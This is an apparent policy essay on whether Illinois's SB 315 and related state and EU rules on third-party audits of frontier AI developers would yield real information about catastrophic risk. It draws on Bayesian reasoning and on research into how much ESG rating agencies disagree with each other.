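# Would mandated third-party responsibility reports reveal anything about frontier AI safety?

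## What the mandated reports are and what would make them informative

A mandated third-party report, or responsibility report, is a periodic account of how an AI developer manages safety, required by law and written or checked by an outside body. Listed companies already pay accountants to examine their books every year, and many also publish reports on their environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct. Lawmakers have begun to extend the idea to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The hope is that an outsider with access will reveal information about catastrophic risk that the public could not otherwise get. Whether that happens depends a good deal on what the outsider has to look for, and so far only one American law specifies this.

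Governor JB Pritzker signed that law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026 (Northern Public Radio, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). It is commonly called SB 315, after its bill number. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a client memo from the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes it as the first law in the United States to require large AI developers to undergo a yearly outside audit.

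### The Illinois audit clause

The duty falls on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The computing threshold may miss dangerous models built with less. A smaller company with an equally powerful model still has to publish a basic description of each new model and report serious incidents to the state, but it doesn't have to be audited.

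Almost everything in the Act depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly limited the term to foreseeable and material risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage to property, and in which a model plays a material part. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Discrimination by a hiring tool, for example, is not covered. These reports will therefore be much narrower than an ESG report, which is arguably an advantage because a narrow report is harder to pad.

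From January 1, 2028, each large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, meaning its own rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. The Act lists ten things the framework must describe, including the thresholds at which the company considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the protections it applies past those thresholds, its security for model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy), and the risks of using models inside the company. The company decides where the thresholds lie and how strong the protections should be.

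The audit duty starts on the same day or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. Each year the developer must retain a third party to audit its compliance. The Act sets a deadline for publishing the report once the developer receives it, but no deadline for the auditor to deliver it, so the first public reports might not appear until late 2028 or even 2029.

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other. The developer picks the auditor and may pay it, but may not tie the payment to the audit's result.

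It is unclear whether anyone fits this description yet. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), an opinion column in CPA Practice Advisor, argues that the Act describes a profession that does not exist. Latham & Watkins expect a small pool of candidates in the short term because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. NetChoice and other technology trade groups made a similar point against the bill. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the objection weak, partly because the 2028 start leaves time to develop auditors and methods, and partly because the required checks are fairly modest.

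The Act is fairly generous about access. It gives the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may insist on security measures, such as review on its own premises, limits on copying or note-taking, and confidentiality. But the clause covers only "materials" and contains no explicit right to test a model or interview staff, though an auditor could try to argue that the job is impossible without them.

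The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", a phrase the Act doesn't define. If there were material deviations, the auditor must describe and explain them and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for carrying out the rules have the power to do so. The report, which the lead auditor must sign, must also state who worked on the audit, what conflicts of interest they have and how the auditor manages them, what methods they used, and what kind of information they saw.

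Under the enacted text of the Illinois Act, the auditor checks compliance only with Section 10, which covers the developer's framework, its published reports on new models, its risk summaries to the state and its public statements about risk. The 72-hour deadline for reporting a critical safety incident and the protections for whistleblowers are outside that section. An auditor could therefore find substantial compliance at a company that kept an incident from the state, unless the company's own framework had promised to report it. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the Act's obligations generally, and Latham & Watkins describe it in much the same way.

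Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish on its website a high-level summary and a copy of the report with "appropriate redactions". It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer may redact what it needs to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

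State officials can ask for access to the report, but the access the Act grants them is also "with redactions". Another section exempts unredacted copies held by the state from public-records requests, so the drafters evidently expected the state to receive some. However, the audit clause doesn't require developers to provide them.

A developer that skips the audit, fails to publish a required document, breaks its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about risk faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. Only the Attorney General can sue. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and a good deal less for the largest developers. The penalty section applies only to developers, so an auditor who wrongly passes a company faces no penalty under it.

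### Following the rules and being safe

An auditor could meet all of these requirements without saying how dangerous the company's models are. The Act requires the auditor to state whether the company followed its rules and to give an opinion on the internal controls that are supposed to keep it compliant. It does not require the auditor to assess how likely or how large the harm is. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, which supports the law, likewise says the audit verifies that a developer kept to its own published framework and does not evaluate what a model can do or whether the safeguards are adequate.

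One hypothetical developer promises to run a specified set of bioweapons tests before every release and to give the results to a named executive who can stop the launch. In a busy year it does this for four releases out of five, and launches the fifth a week before the results come in. Another developer promises only that it "may" consult outside experts about such risks where appropriate, and consults nobody. The first developer has a deviation that its auditor may well have to describe in public, and it could owe the state money, while the second has complied with its own rules. A reader who took the two audit results at face value would probably rank the companies in the wrong order.

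The NYU Stern Center quotes a phrase of this type, "we may also solicit external expert input", from the frameworks that developers already publish, and concludes that nobody can meaningfully audit such a commitment. The penalties could make this worse. A developer that makes only vague promises is less likely to be fined for breaking one, so a cautious lawyer might well advise vagueness.

Auditors may still have to consider risk, because they check compliance with Section 10, which also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose a company announces that its new model poses very little risk. To decide whether that is misleading, an auditor would seem to need some view of the risk. But the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a cautious auditor could ask only whether the company had grounds for its statement. We won't know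 which approach auditors will take until the first reports appear.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. An auditor with access to the full assessments can also compare them with the summary, and this check could matter more in practice. It would catch a company that reported a bad test result as a good one, but not one whose tests were too easy.

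The Act does produce risk findings, but the developer writes them, and the public will never see some of them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, a large developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

Limiting the audit to compliance is defensible. The NYU Stern Center notes that safety benchmarks remain contested, and an auditor who had to put a figure on catastrophic risk would have little agreed method for doing so. The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to federal securities law, under which the government requires disclosure and leaves the judgement to the public. The comparison is limited because a financial auditor confirms figures, such as profit, that readers can use directly and compare across companies, while the Illinois auditor confirms that a company followed its own rules,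 which readers still have to evaluate.

### Audits, evaluations, ratings and assurance

People often call any outside review of an AI system an "audit," which causes confusion because different kinds of review produce different kinds of knowledge.

An audit, in the narrower sense used here, is an outside check of a company's claims or practices against stated criteria, using information that the public does not have. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. For instance, researchers might test whether a model can break into a simulated company network. Evaluation results are usually closer to a finding about risk than audit results are, but risk also depends on who can access the model and what safeguards are in place.

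A rating is a score or grade for comparing companies, and raters often base it only on public information. Assurance is the accounting term for the confidence an auditor's conclusion is meant to give. It has two levels, limited and reasonable, and SB 315 does not name either.

These activities can build on one another. Staff or outside evaluators test a model, the safety framework determines what the company should do about the results, an auditor checks that the company did it, and somebody else may turn the published report into a rating. Illinois requires only the audit to be done by an outsider. A developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess risk, and its reports on new models must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Latham & Watkins point out, about the same wording in California and New York, that the company is describing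 its own policy. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so.

### Other states and the European Union

California was the first state to require published frameworks, but it did not require an audit. The governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025 (Governor of California, 2025), and it took effect at the start of 2026. The law requires developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as versions of one template, with the audit as Illinois's most notable addition.

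New York's RAISE Act does not currently require an audit. The legislature first passed an audit requirement similar to the Illinois one, but the NYU Stern Center says it was dropped during months of negotiation in which industry had heavy influence. The center favours audits and wants other states to go further, so New York's negotiators might describe the process differently. Akerman's lawyers observe that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework.

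*California enacts new AI auditing laws* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more bills, this time on the auditors themselves, on September 9, 2026. OpenAI supported both. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that California was building its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing.

One of the two, SB 813, requires a state agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risk. Developers don't have to hire one, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. Each designated organization must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its own methods, governance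 and funding, but the report need not include any findings about developers.

According to the legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier draft would have given these bodies more weight by having courts presume that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care. Under the enacted law, an audit is merely relevant evidence.

Under the companion law, AB 1405, California will open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date unregistered people may not sell or conduct the audits the law covers (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Registered auditors must meet standards of independence and give the company a signed report. Both laws define these audits as checks of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The audits would therefore again produce findings about compliance, even though SB 813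 calls for auditors who can assess risk.

Virginia is at an earlier stage, and its HB 797 places no reporting duty on developers for now. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October 2026 article by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, reports that the law directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors. A bill could follow in early 2027.

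The European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test those models, unless a model is at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed, or the developer searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. The results feed into a report, which should therefore come closer to a finding about risk than an Illinois report does. But the report goes to the EU's AI Office. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication would help to assess or reduce the risk.

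A federal rule could replace the Illinois audit. SB 315 lets a developer comply by meeting a federal standard instead, if the state agency has designated that standard and it includes independent audits at least roughly as strict. Those audits would have to cover the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks, which is arguably a better target than that of the Illinois audit.

### How much a report should change a reader's mind

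A report is informative if its findings would probably have been different had the developer's real risk been different. Even a long, accurate report can be uninformative, because everything in it could be true of both a safe company and a dangerous one.

Suppose one developer in five has poor safety controls, and a reader doesn't know which ones. How much a passed audit should reassure the reader depends on how often the auditor passes developers of each kind. Say a weak audit passes 95% of developers with sound controls and 90% of those with poor controls.

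Imagine 1,000 developers (there are nowhere near that many, but round numbers help). Of these, 800 have sound controls and 760 of them pass. The other 200 have poor controls and 180 of them pass. That makes 940 passes, of which 180 went to poorly controlled companies:

P(poor controls, given a pass) = 180 / 940 ≈ 19%

A complete, signed audit has lowered a sensible reader's estimate by only about one percentage point, from 20% to 19%.

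If the auditor is better at spotting trouble and passes only 30% of the poorly controlled developers, with everything else the same, 60 of them pass instead of 180. Total passes fall to 820, and the chance that a passing developer has poor controls drops to 60 / 820, or about 7%. Failing results differ even more between the two auditors.

| | Weak audit | Strong audit |
|---|---|---|
| Sound developers that pass | 95% | 95% |
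| Poorly controlled developers that pass | 90% | 30% |
| All developers that pass | 94% | 82% |
| Chance of poor controls before the audit | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of poor controls after a pass | 19% | 7% |
| Chance of poor controls after a fail | 33% | 78% |

A fail from the weak audit gives some information, because it raises the chance of poor controls from 20% to 33%. But two thirds of the companies that fail it have sound controls, and fails are rare. Averaged over passes and fails, the strong audit gives the reader about sixty times as much information as the weak one (roughly 0.27 bits against 0.005, where one bit is the information from a fair coin toss).

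People who disagree about the starting figure of one in five will reach different conclusions about a developer, but they can still agree on how informative an audit is, because its likelihood ratios don't depend on that figure. A likelihood ratio is the chance that a poorly controlled developer gets a certain result, divided by the chance that a sound one gets it. A result with a ratio of 1 is worthless as evidence. A pass has a ratio of 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.95, in the weak audit and about 0.32 in the strong one. A fail has a ratio of 2 in the weak audit and 14 in the strong one. Someone who thinks that half of all developers have poor controls should put the chance that a particular developer does at 49% after it passes the weak audit, or 24% after it passes the strong one.

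All of these numbers are invented, and nobody yet knows the real ones for AI audits, which is itself a difficulty. The weak and strong audits treat sound companies identically, and both would give any company that passed the same verdict, "substantially complied". A reader with a single passing report cannot tell from the verdict which kind of audit produced it.

The table covers only controls, but people want to know about harm. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer with poor controls has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and a developer with sound controls has a 1% chance. Before any audit, the reader should estimate the chance at 1.4%. A strong pass lowers that estimate to about 1.1%, and a strong fail raises it to about 2.6%. A weak pass leaves it at 1.4%, to one decimal place.

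If the controls guard against the wrong thing, so that developers that follow them are as dangerous as those that don't, even a perfect audit of controls doesn't change the estimate of harm. A compliance audit is informative about risk only to the extent that following the company's rules affects that risk, and SB 315 lets the company decide what those rules contain.

Besides giving a verdict, the Illinois reports must describe material deviations and assess the internal controls in detail. Each specific fact in those passages has its own likelihood ratio. If an auditor wrote that a company had released a model before finishing the tests that its framework requires, that sentence could change a reader's view considerably, even if the report found substantial compliance overall. How much the public learns therefore depends heavily on whether the published copy includes such sentences. Developers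 may not redact a passage just because it is embarrassing, but an account of how a safety test went wrong may well touch on trade secrets or cybersecurity, and the developer makes the initial decision about what to redact.

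## Three views on what the reports would reveal

Nobody has seen an Illinois audit report yet, so the debate over what the reports will reveal is mostly about what auditors can do. Some people expect outsiders with confidential access to find things that the public can't. Others expect reassuring reports that contain little information. A third group thinks the reports will be informative only if a public authority sets the questions and can enter the companies to check the answers.

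### The access view

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for outside audits. Several co-authors work at organisations that test AI systems, so they know the work well, and some might also gain from more of it. Not every co-author endorses every claim. Their argument is roughly as follows.

1. The public can't see what it would need to see. A developer may use its most dangerous systems only internally, or give a version with fewer guardrails to selected customers. Companies also withhold details of how someone might use a model to build a weapon. Much of this secrecy is legitimate, so demanding more publication won't solve the problem.
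2. Developers can't credibly vouch for themselves. They compete on capability and speed while deciding whether their own product is too risky to release, and their safety teams can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early. Even without that pressure, close-knit teams are prone to groupthink.
3. Outsiders with access do find problems. The British and American government AI institutes tested models before release and identified safety issues, which the developers then fixed.
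4. Other industries already show their secrets to outsiders. Companies open their files to financial auditors, to possible buyers and to the hackers they hire to test their security, all under strict confidentiality terms.
5. A qualified outsider can therefore read the secret material and publish a conclusion that other people can rely on, without publishing the secrets.

The third premise is the only one based on results from AI itself, and it doesn't fully apply to Illinois. Those testers worked for governments and tested models, whereas an Illinois auditor will mainly read documents to check whether a company kept its promises. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to go much further by interviewing staff, choosing their own tests and judging a company's practices against outside standards as well as its own policies. They also warn that audits without public oversight could become "compliance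 theater".

They also argue that a developer may invest in better safeguards earlier if it expects an outsider to read its files. The audit could then make a company safer even if the published report contains little of interest, though readers might not be able to tell.

Supporters of the Illinois law make a more modest case. The Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to act like financial accounting firms, investigating and verifying safety protocols and legal compliance. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights hopes the law will itself create auditors, standards and methods, and suggests the state emergency management agency could help by issuing non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, called it "a huge step forward". But Capitol News Illinois, a nonprofit news service, also quotes him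 conceding that a company could do everything in its framework, have the auditor confirm it, and still release something risky.

If the access view is right, the first Illinois reports should contain facts the developers would not have volunteered. An auditor might describe a test the company skipped, a launch without the required approval, or a published risk summary that was more optimistic than the confidential assessment behind it. The reports should also vary, because the companies differ. But developers have until 2028 to fix such problems. If they use the time well, the auditors may have little to report, and supporters could fairly call that a success.

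### The ritual view

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, gave the sceptical view its classic form in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), written about Britain, where auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu raised a similar worry about AI in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), where "audit-washing" is a play on greenwashing. The sceptical case about frontier developers combines these two arguments.

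1. Auditors need something they can check. It is hard to verify directly that a hospital gives good care, so auditors examine the hospital's system for managing the quality of care. They end up checking controls rather than the thing that the controls are for.
2. Organisations make themselves auditable. They write procedures and keep records with the auditor in mind. In some places the records drift away from the real work, and in others producing them crowds the real work out.
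3. Outsiders can rarely tell a good audit from a bad one, since most of the time nothing dramatic follows either. When a scandal does expose a bad audit, people tend to blame the auditor and call for more auditing.
4. The word "audit" reassures people anyway. Goodman and Trehu argue that a vague or weak audit can be worse than none, because it lends a harmful system the appearance of approval.
5. Frontier AI offers auditors even less to check against than the fields Power studied. It has no agreed safety standard and no established profession to enforce one.

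Many people accept the last premise without accepting the conclusion. In their CPA Practice Advisor column, two co-founders of an AI assurance company point out that the Illinois law sets up no licence, registry or board to discipline bad auditors. They don't consider this a flaw in the law, because they think professions usually start this way. Underwriters Laboratories began testing electrical products in Chicago in 1894, when faulty wiring was burning down buildings. The city's Board of Trade had earlier created standard grades for grain so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load.

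These precedents support the sceptics more than the column suggests. Someone who tests a lamp can see whether it catches fire, and a grain inspector can look at the grain. According to the column, people first find a way to measure a technology, and then a profession forms around the measurement. But Illinois has ordered the audits while experts still disagree about how to measure the danger.

Industry opponents of the bill made some of the same points in committee and in letters to lawmakers. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, warned of "process for process's sake", according to Akerman, and wanted Illinois to study the idea first, as Virginia and Connecticut had done. John Curran, the Republican leader in the state Senate, said he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. *Bill regulating powerful AI models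 advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that later amendments clarified who may do the job. But TechNet, another trade group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. These groups represent companies that might have to pay for audits. They object partly that auditors would have too much discretion, which doesn't necessarily mean the audits would find nothing.

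On the ritual view, the first reports will be long and similar. Auditors will find that every developer "substantially complied". The deviations they list will be late paperwork or incomplete training records, and they will recommend better documentation. Developers will probably make their frameworks vaguer before 2028, and afterwards they'll mention the audit whenever a customer or legislator asks about safety.

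A batch of clean reports wouldn't prove the sceptics right, though, because honest auditors would write much the same thing if every developer had followed its rules. Power's argument is also about a tendency toward ritual, which is compatible with some audits finding serious problems.

### The public-authority view

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a plan for federal regulation, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, in August 2026. ARI considers the state laws necessary steps but objects that they don't guarantee an adequate framework. It bases its case for a public examiner on these premises.

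1. If companies define safety on their own terms, there is no standard to check them against. An auditor can confirm that a developer follows its framework (ARI calls this compliance assurance), but somebody also has to decide whether the framework is good enough (adequacy assurance).
2. Deciding what is good enough is a matter of public policy, so the government should never delegate it.
3. There is no healthy market of private verifiers today, and there may never be one. A plan for public safety shouldn't depend on its appearing.
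4. Examiners need to test models as well as inspect the company. A test can show that a model crossed a danger threshold and the company did nothing about it. An inspection can show that the company never ran the test.
5. Findings need consequences, and only the government can impose binding ones. It can also reopen the matter when a whistleblower or an incident report gives it cause.

The plan would cover developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for five kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, AI that automates AI research, large-scale manipulation, and AI that acts outside human control. Safety margins could never fall below those of the previous cycle. Government teams would test the models. A standing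 oversight team would examine each company's practices, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks.

The government does all the examining at first, and private auditors could join later in stages. Once a designated official certifies that enough accredited auditors exist for a given kind of risk, a developer gets two examiners for that risk, the government and an auditor the developer chooses. In the last stage both examiners are private, but the government assigns one of them. Throughout, the government also keeps some examinations for itself so that it can repeat an auditor's work. Developers' fees pass through a fund that the regulator runs. If two examiners' findings differ markedly, the difference triggers a review.

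The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start, the AI policy publication Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for evaluators inside labs in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). An evaluator who is there all year could notice things that a company would never put in a file for an examiner who visits once a year, but neither proposal is law.

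The main objection, which Brundage and colleagues argue, is that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts and to match the pace of private AI development. They also don't want a single institution to hold all the power over AI oversight. ARI would give the examiners dedicated funding and special hiring authority, and it expects the shortage to be one of volume rather than competence. I suspect much depends on who is right, because an examiner who can't follow the work will have to take the company's word for it, no matter who employs the examiner.

 

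Brundage and colleagues want governments to set baseline standards, accredit auditors and punish negligent ones, so the two plans are closer than they first appear. They differ mainly on who examines companies in the early years and whether a private auditor may judge a company's safeguards inadequate.

ARI's plan might also inform the government much better than it informs the public. Developers would publish their frameworks, test results and regular risk reports. But their quarterly filings on automated research would be confidential apart from summaries of one category, and the plan includes no commitment to publish examiners' findings about individual companies.

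On the public-authority view, the first Illinois reports could be accurate and still mislead, because each auditor will measure a company against promises that the company wrote. Readers won't be able to compare the results, and the state will have little means of finding out what an auditor missed, because the law gives it no examiners of its own. On this view, better auditors wouldn't fix the problem, since they would still be checking whether a company kept its own promises.

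### Where the views part

The first reports may not settle the dispute, since clean reports would fit all three views. A report of a serious and embarrassing failure would count against the ritual view, but it wouldn't show how many failures other auditors had missed. Evidence from elsewhere can help answer six narrower questions.

The access view depends on two competent assessors of the same company reaching the same verdict reasonably often. Otherwise, a verdict will reflect the choice of auditor as much as the company. Sceptics expect assessors to disagree wherever standards are loose. ARI's plan assumes some disagreement and uses it as a warning sign.

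How hard do auditors look? An auditor who accepts a company's written account may miss what one who reruns the tests would find.

Illinois lets the developer choose and pay its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues think this arrangement has caused recurring problems in other industries and want alternatives. ARI would eventually have the government assign one of the two auditors. A sceptic could reply that an auditor paid by the government can still do a superficial audit.

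Access helps an auditor find what a company leaves out only if the auditor knows what to ask for, and the public learns of a finding only if it isn't redacted.

The ritual view is hard to defend if audits and inspections in other industries have regularly identified companies before they failed. If they have mostly passed those companies, the view's opponents need to explain why AI would be different.

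The method may not suit rare disasters. Financial auditors can learn from many past errors, but the kind of catastrophe Illinois is concerned about might happen once or never. Even for more ordinary harms, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview from the Center for Democracy and Technology, describes it as "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. A government examiner would face the same difficulty.

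## Would different assessors give the same company the same verdict?

Illinois requires only one auditor per developer each year, so the public will not be able to tell whether another auditor would have reached a different verdict.

ESG ratings offer some of the best evidence on how much assessors differ, since several agencies rate the same companies. The comparison is imperfect because ESG raters work largely from public information and questionnaires, while an Illinois auditor will read internal documents. But both have to turn a loose idea of good conduct into a judgement about a particular firm.

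### Six ratings of the same 924 companies

In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared the ratings of six agencies: KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI. They obtained the 709 indicators behind the ratings as well as the final scores, and focused on the 924 companies that all six rated in 2014.

The average correlation between two agencies' ratings was 0.54, and the pairs ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. A correlation of 1 would mean that two agencies' scores moved together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they had no linear relationship. (Accounts of an earlier draft with five agencies, such as one from MIT Sloan, give an average of 0.61.)

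Suppose two agencies' scores have a correlation of 0.54, and each agency fails the fifth of companies it scores lowest. If the scores follow a bell curve, a company that fails with one agency has about a 46% chance of failing with the other, compared with 20% if the scores were unrelated. A company that failed could therefore try the other agency and have a slightly better than even chance of passing.

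Credit ratings from different agencies, by contrast, have a correlation of about 0.99. Berg and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. Creditworthiness has a fairly clear definition, the probability of default, while people disagree about what good ESG performance is. Companies have also had a century to settle how they report their finances. AI safety currently resembles ESG in both respects, though less so where a law defines the risk as narrowly as Illinois does.

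The agencies agreed more about the environment (an average correlation of 0.53) than about social matters (0.42) or governance (0.30). This is a little discouraging for AI audits, because governance is the heading closest to the internal controls that an Illinois auditor must assess. Two agencies' scores had a correlation of only 0.59 even on whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board, which anyone can look up. On lobbying, one pair of agencies' scores had a negative correlation, so companies that scored well with one tended to score badly with the other.

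In an earlier draft of the paper, Berg, Koelbel and Rigobon (2020) also counted how many companies all six agencies placed in the top fifth. They found 15. Perfect agreement would have produced 184 and random scoring less than one on average, so the ratings clearly have something in common. The agencies agreed less about companies near the top than about those further down, which suggests that a bad rating is somewhat more trustworthy than a good one.

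### Three ways to disagree

Two assessors can differ in what they look at (scope), how they measure it (measurement), and how much each part counts (weight). The table below uses invented scores out of 100 for one AI developer. It starts with assessor A's rating and changes one thing at a time until it reaches assessor B's.

| | Testing | Security | Whistleblower protection | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
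| Assessor A | 80 × 50% | 60 × 50% | not assessed | 70 |
| With B's measure of testing | 40 × 50% | 60 × 50% | not assessed | 50 |
| And B's weights | 40 × 75% | 60 × 25% | not assessed | 45 |
| And B's scope (assessor B) | 40 × 45% | 60 × 15% | 20 × 40% | 35 |

Assessor A gave the developer 80 for testing because the developer publishes a long list of tests. Assessor B looked at how hard the testers had tried to make the model misbehave, and gave it 40. That difference in measurement accounts for 20 of the 35 points between their overall scores. B's heavier weight on testing accounts for 5, and its decision to look at whistleblower protection accounts for the other 10.

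Real ratings are harder to take apart, because the agencies organise their indicators in incompatible ways. Berg and colleagues sorted the 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water or product safety, and used regressions to estimate how much weight each agency gave to each category. They could then write the difference between two agencies' ratings of a company, Δ, as a sum:

Δ = Δ(scope) + Δ(measurement) + Δ(weight)

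Each part's contribution is its covariance with Δ across all the companies, divided by the variance of Δ. On average across the fifteen pairs of agencies, measurement contributed 56% of the disagreement, scope 38% and weight 6%.

Individual pairs of raters vary widely around these averages. Measurement contributed 79% of the disagreement between Moody's ESG and Refinitiv, but only 17% between KLD and MSCI, which belong to the same company and probably share data. With a different statistical method, scope mattered as much as measurement, and weight was minor under both methods.

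That ordering makes an easy fix unlikely. Assessors can settle a dispute about weights by agreeing on a formula, and a law can settle much of the dispute about scope by listing what they must examine, as the Illinois Act partly does. But the Act leaves measurement to "generally accepted auditing standards" that barely exist for frontier AI. Two auditors could read the same framework and the same test records and still disagree about whether a rushed round of testing satisfies the framework.

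### When one impression colours every score

Berg and colleagues also found that part of the measurement problem is systematic. An agency that gave a company a good score in one category tended to give it good scores in others, even after allowing for how good the company was overall and in each category. They call this the rater effect, known in psychology as the halo effect.

The company being scored accounted for 22% of the variation in category scores. Allowing each agency to have its own general opinion of each company raised the figure to 38%. The difference of 16 percentage points is the rater effect, which was 15 points when the analysis also allowed companies to be better in some categories than others.

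One possible reason is that agencies assign analysts to companies rather than to topics, so one analyst's general view of a company affects every score. Another is that some agencies won't give a good score on a question that a company leaves blank, whatever the company actually does, so a company that ignores questionnaires scores badly on every topic.

An AI audit seems fairly exposed to the first problem, because one team will spend weeks or months inside one company, perhaps year after year, and will form an opinion of the people there. With no second team reviewing the same files, nobody could tell how much of the report reflects that opinion.

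### Whether more disclosure would help

In *Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?*, Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2022) tested whether missing information explains the disagreement and found that agencies disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. The pattern also appeared when governments made disclosure mandatory. Agencies disagreed more about outcomes than about policies.

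More disclosure can increase disagreement between raters. Without information, they may all give the same low or average score, whereas a 200-page report gives them a lot to interpret differently. It is also much easier to agree that a company has a safety policy than to agree on whether the policy worked.

Berg and colleagues recommend harmonised disclosure, which isn't the same as more disclosure. If every company had to report the same quantity in the same units, raters would have less to interpret. Illinois instead lets each developer design its own framework.

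Under the EU's 2024 regulation on ESG rating activities, which began to apply in July 2026, rating agencies need authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority, must publish more about their methods, and must manage conflicts of interest. An agency that combines environmental, social and governance scores into one number must disclose the weights. The regulation doesn't impose a common method. It should make disagreements between agencies easier to understand, but it does least about differences in how they measure the same thing, which are the largest source of disagreement.

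One argument for that restraint comes from Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023), who oppose standardising the ratings themselves because a standard would fix an imperfect measure in place and companies would learn to manipulate it. The argument is probably stronger for AI safety testing, which is changing much faster than ESG.

### What noisy ratings can still predict

Disagreement doesn't make ratings worthless. If each rater's score is the truth plus an independent error, the errors partly cancel when you average them. With *k* raters and an average correlation of *r*, the reliability of the average is:

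reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For six agencies and a correlation of 0.54 between them, the reliability of their average rating is 3.24 / 3.70, or about 0.88. The square root of the reliability gives the correlation with the truth, which would be about 0.94 for the average of all six agencies and 0.73 for a single one. These figures assume that the agencies' errors are independent, which is doubtful because the agencies all rely on company disclosures. To the extent that the errors are independent, the average of several mediocre assessors can be more accurate than one good assessor.

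Berg, Jay and colleagues conclude emphatically that ESG scores contain a signal despite the noise, especially in their link to stock returns. That finding is useful to an investor but is of little use for judging harm, since a share price can rise for many reasons unrelated to how a company treats its workers or its rivers.

In *Stock Price Reactions to ESG News*, Serafeim and Yoon (2023) tested whether ratings predicted later news about companies' ESG conduct, which is closer to what an AI regulator would want to know. The average rating across agencies did predict it, but less well for companies on which the agencies disagreed. Disagreement is therefore a sign that a company's ratings deserve less trust. News is only a rough measure of conduct, because journalists miss things and large companies get more attention.

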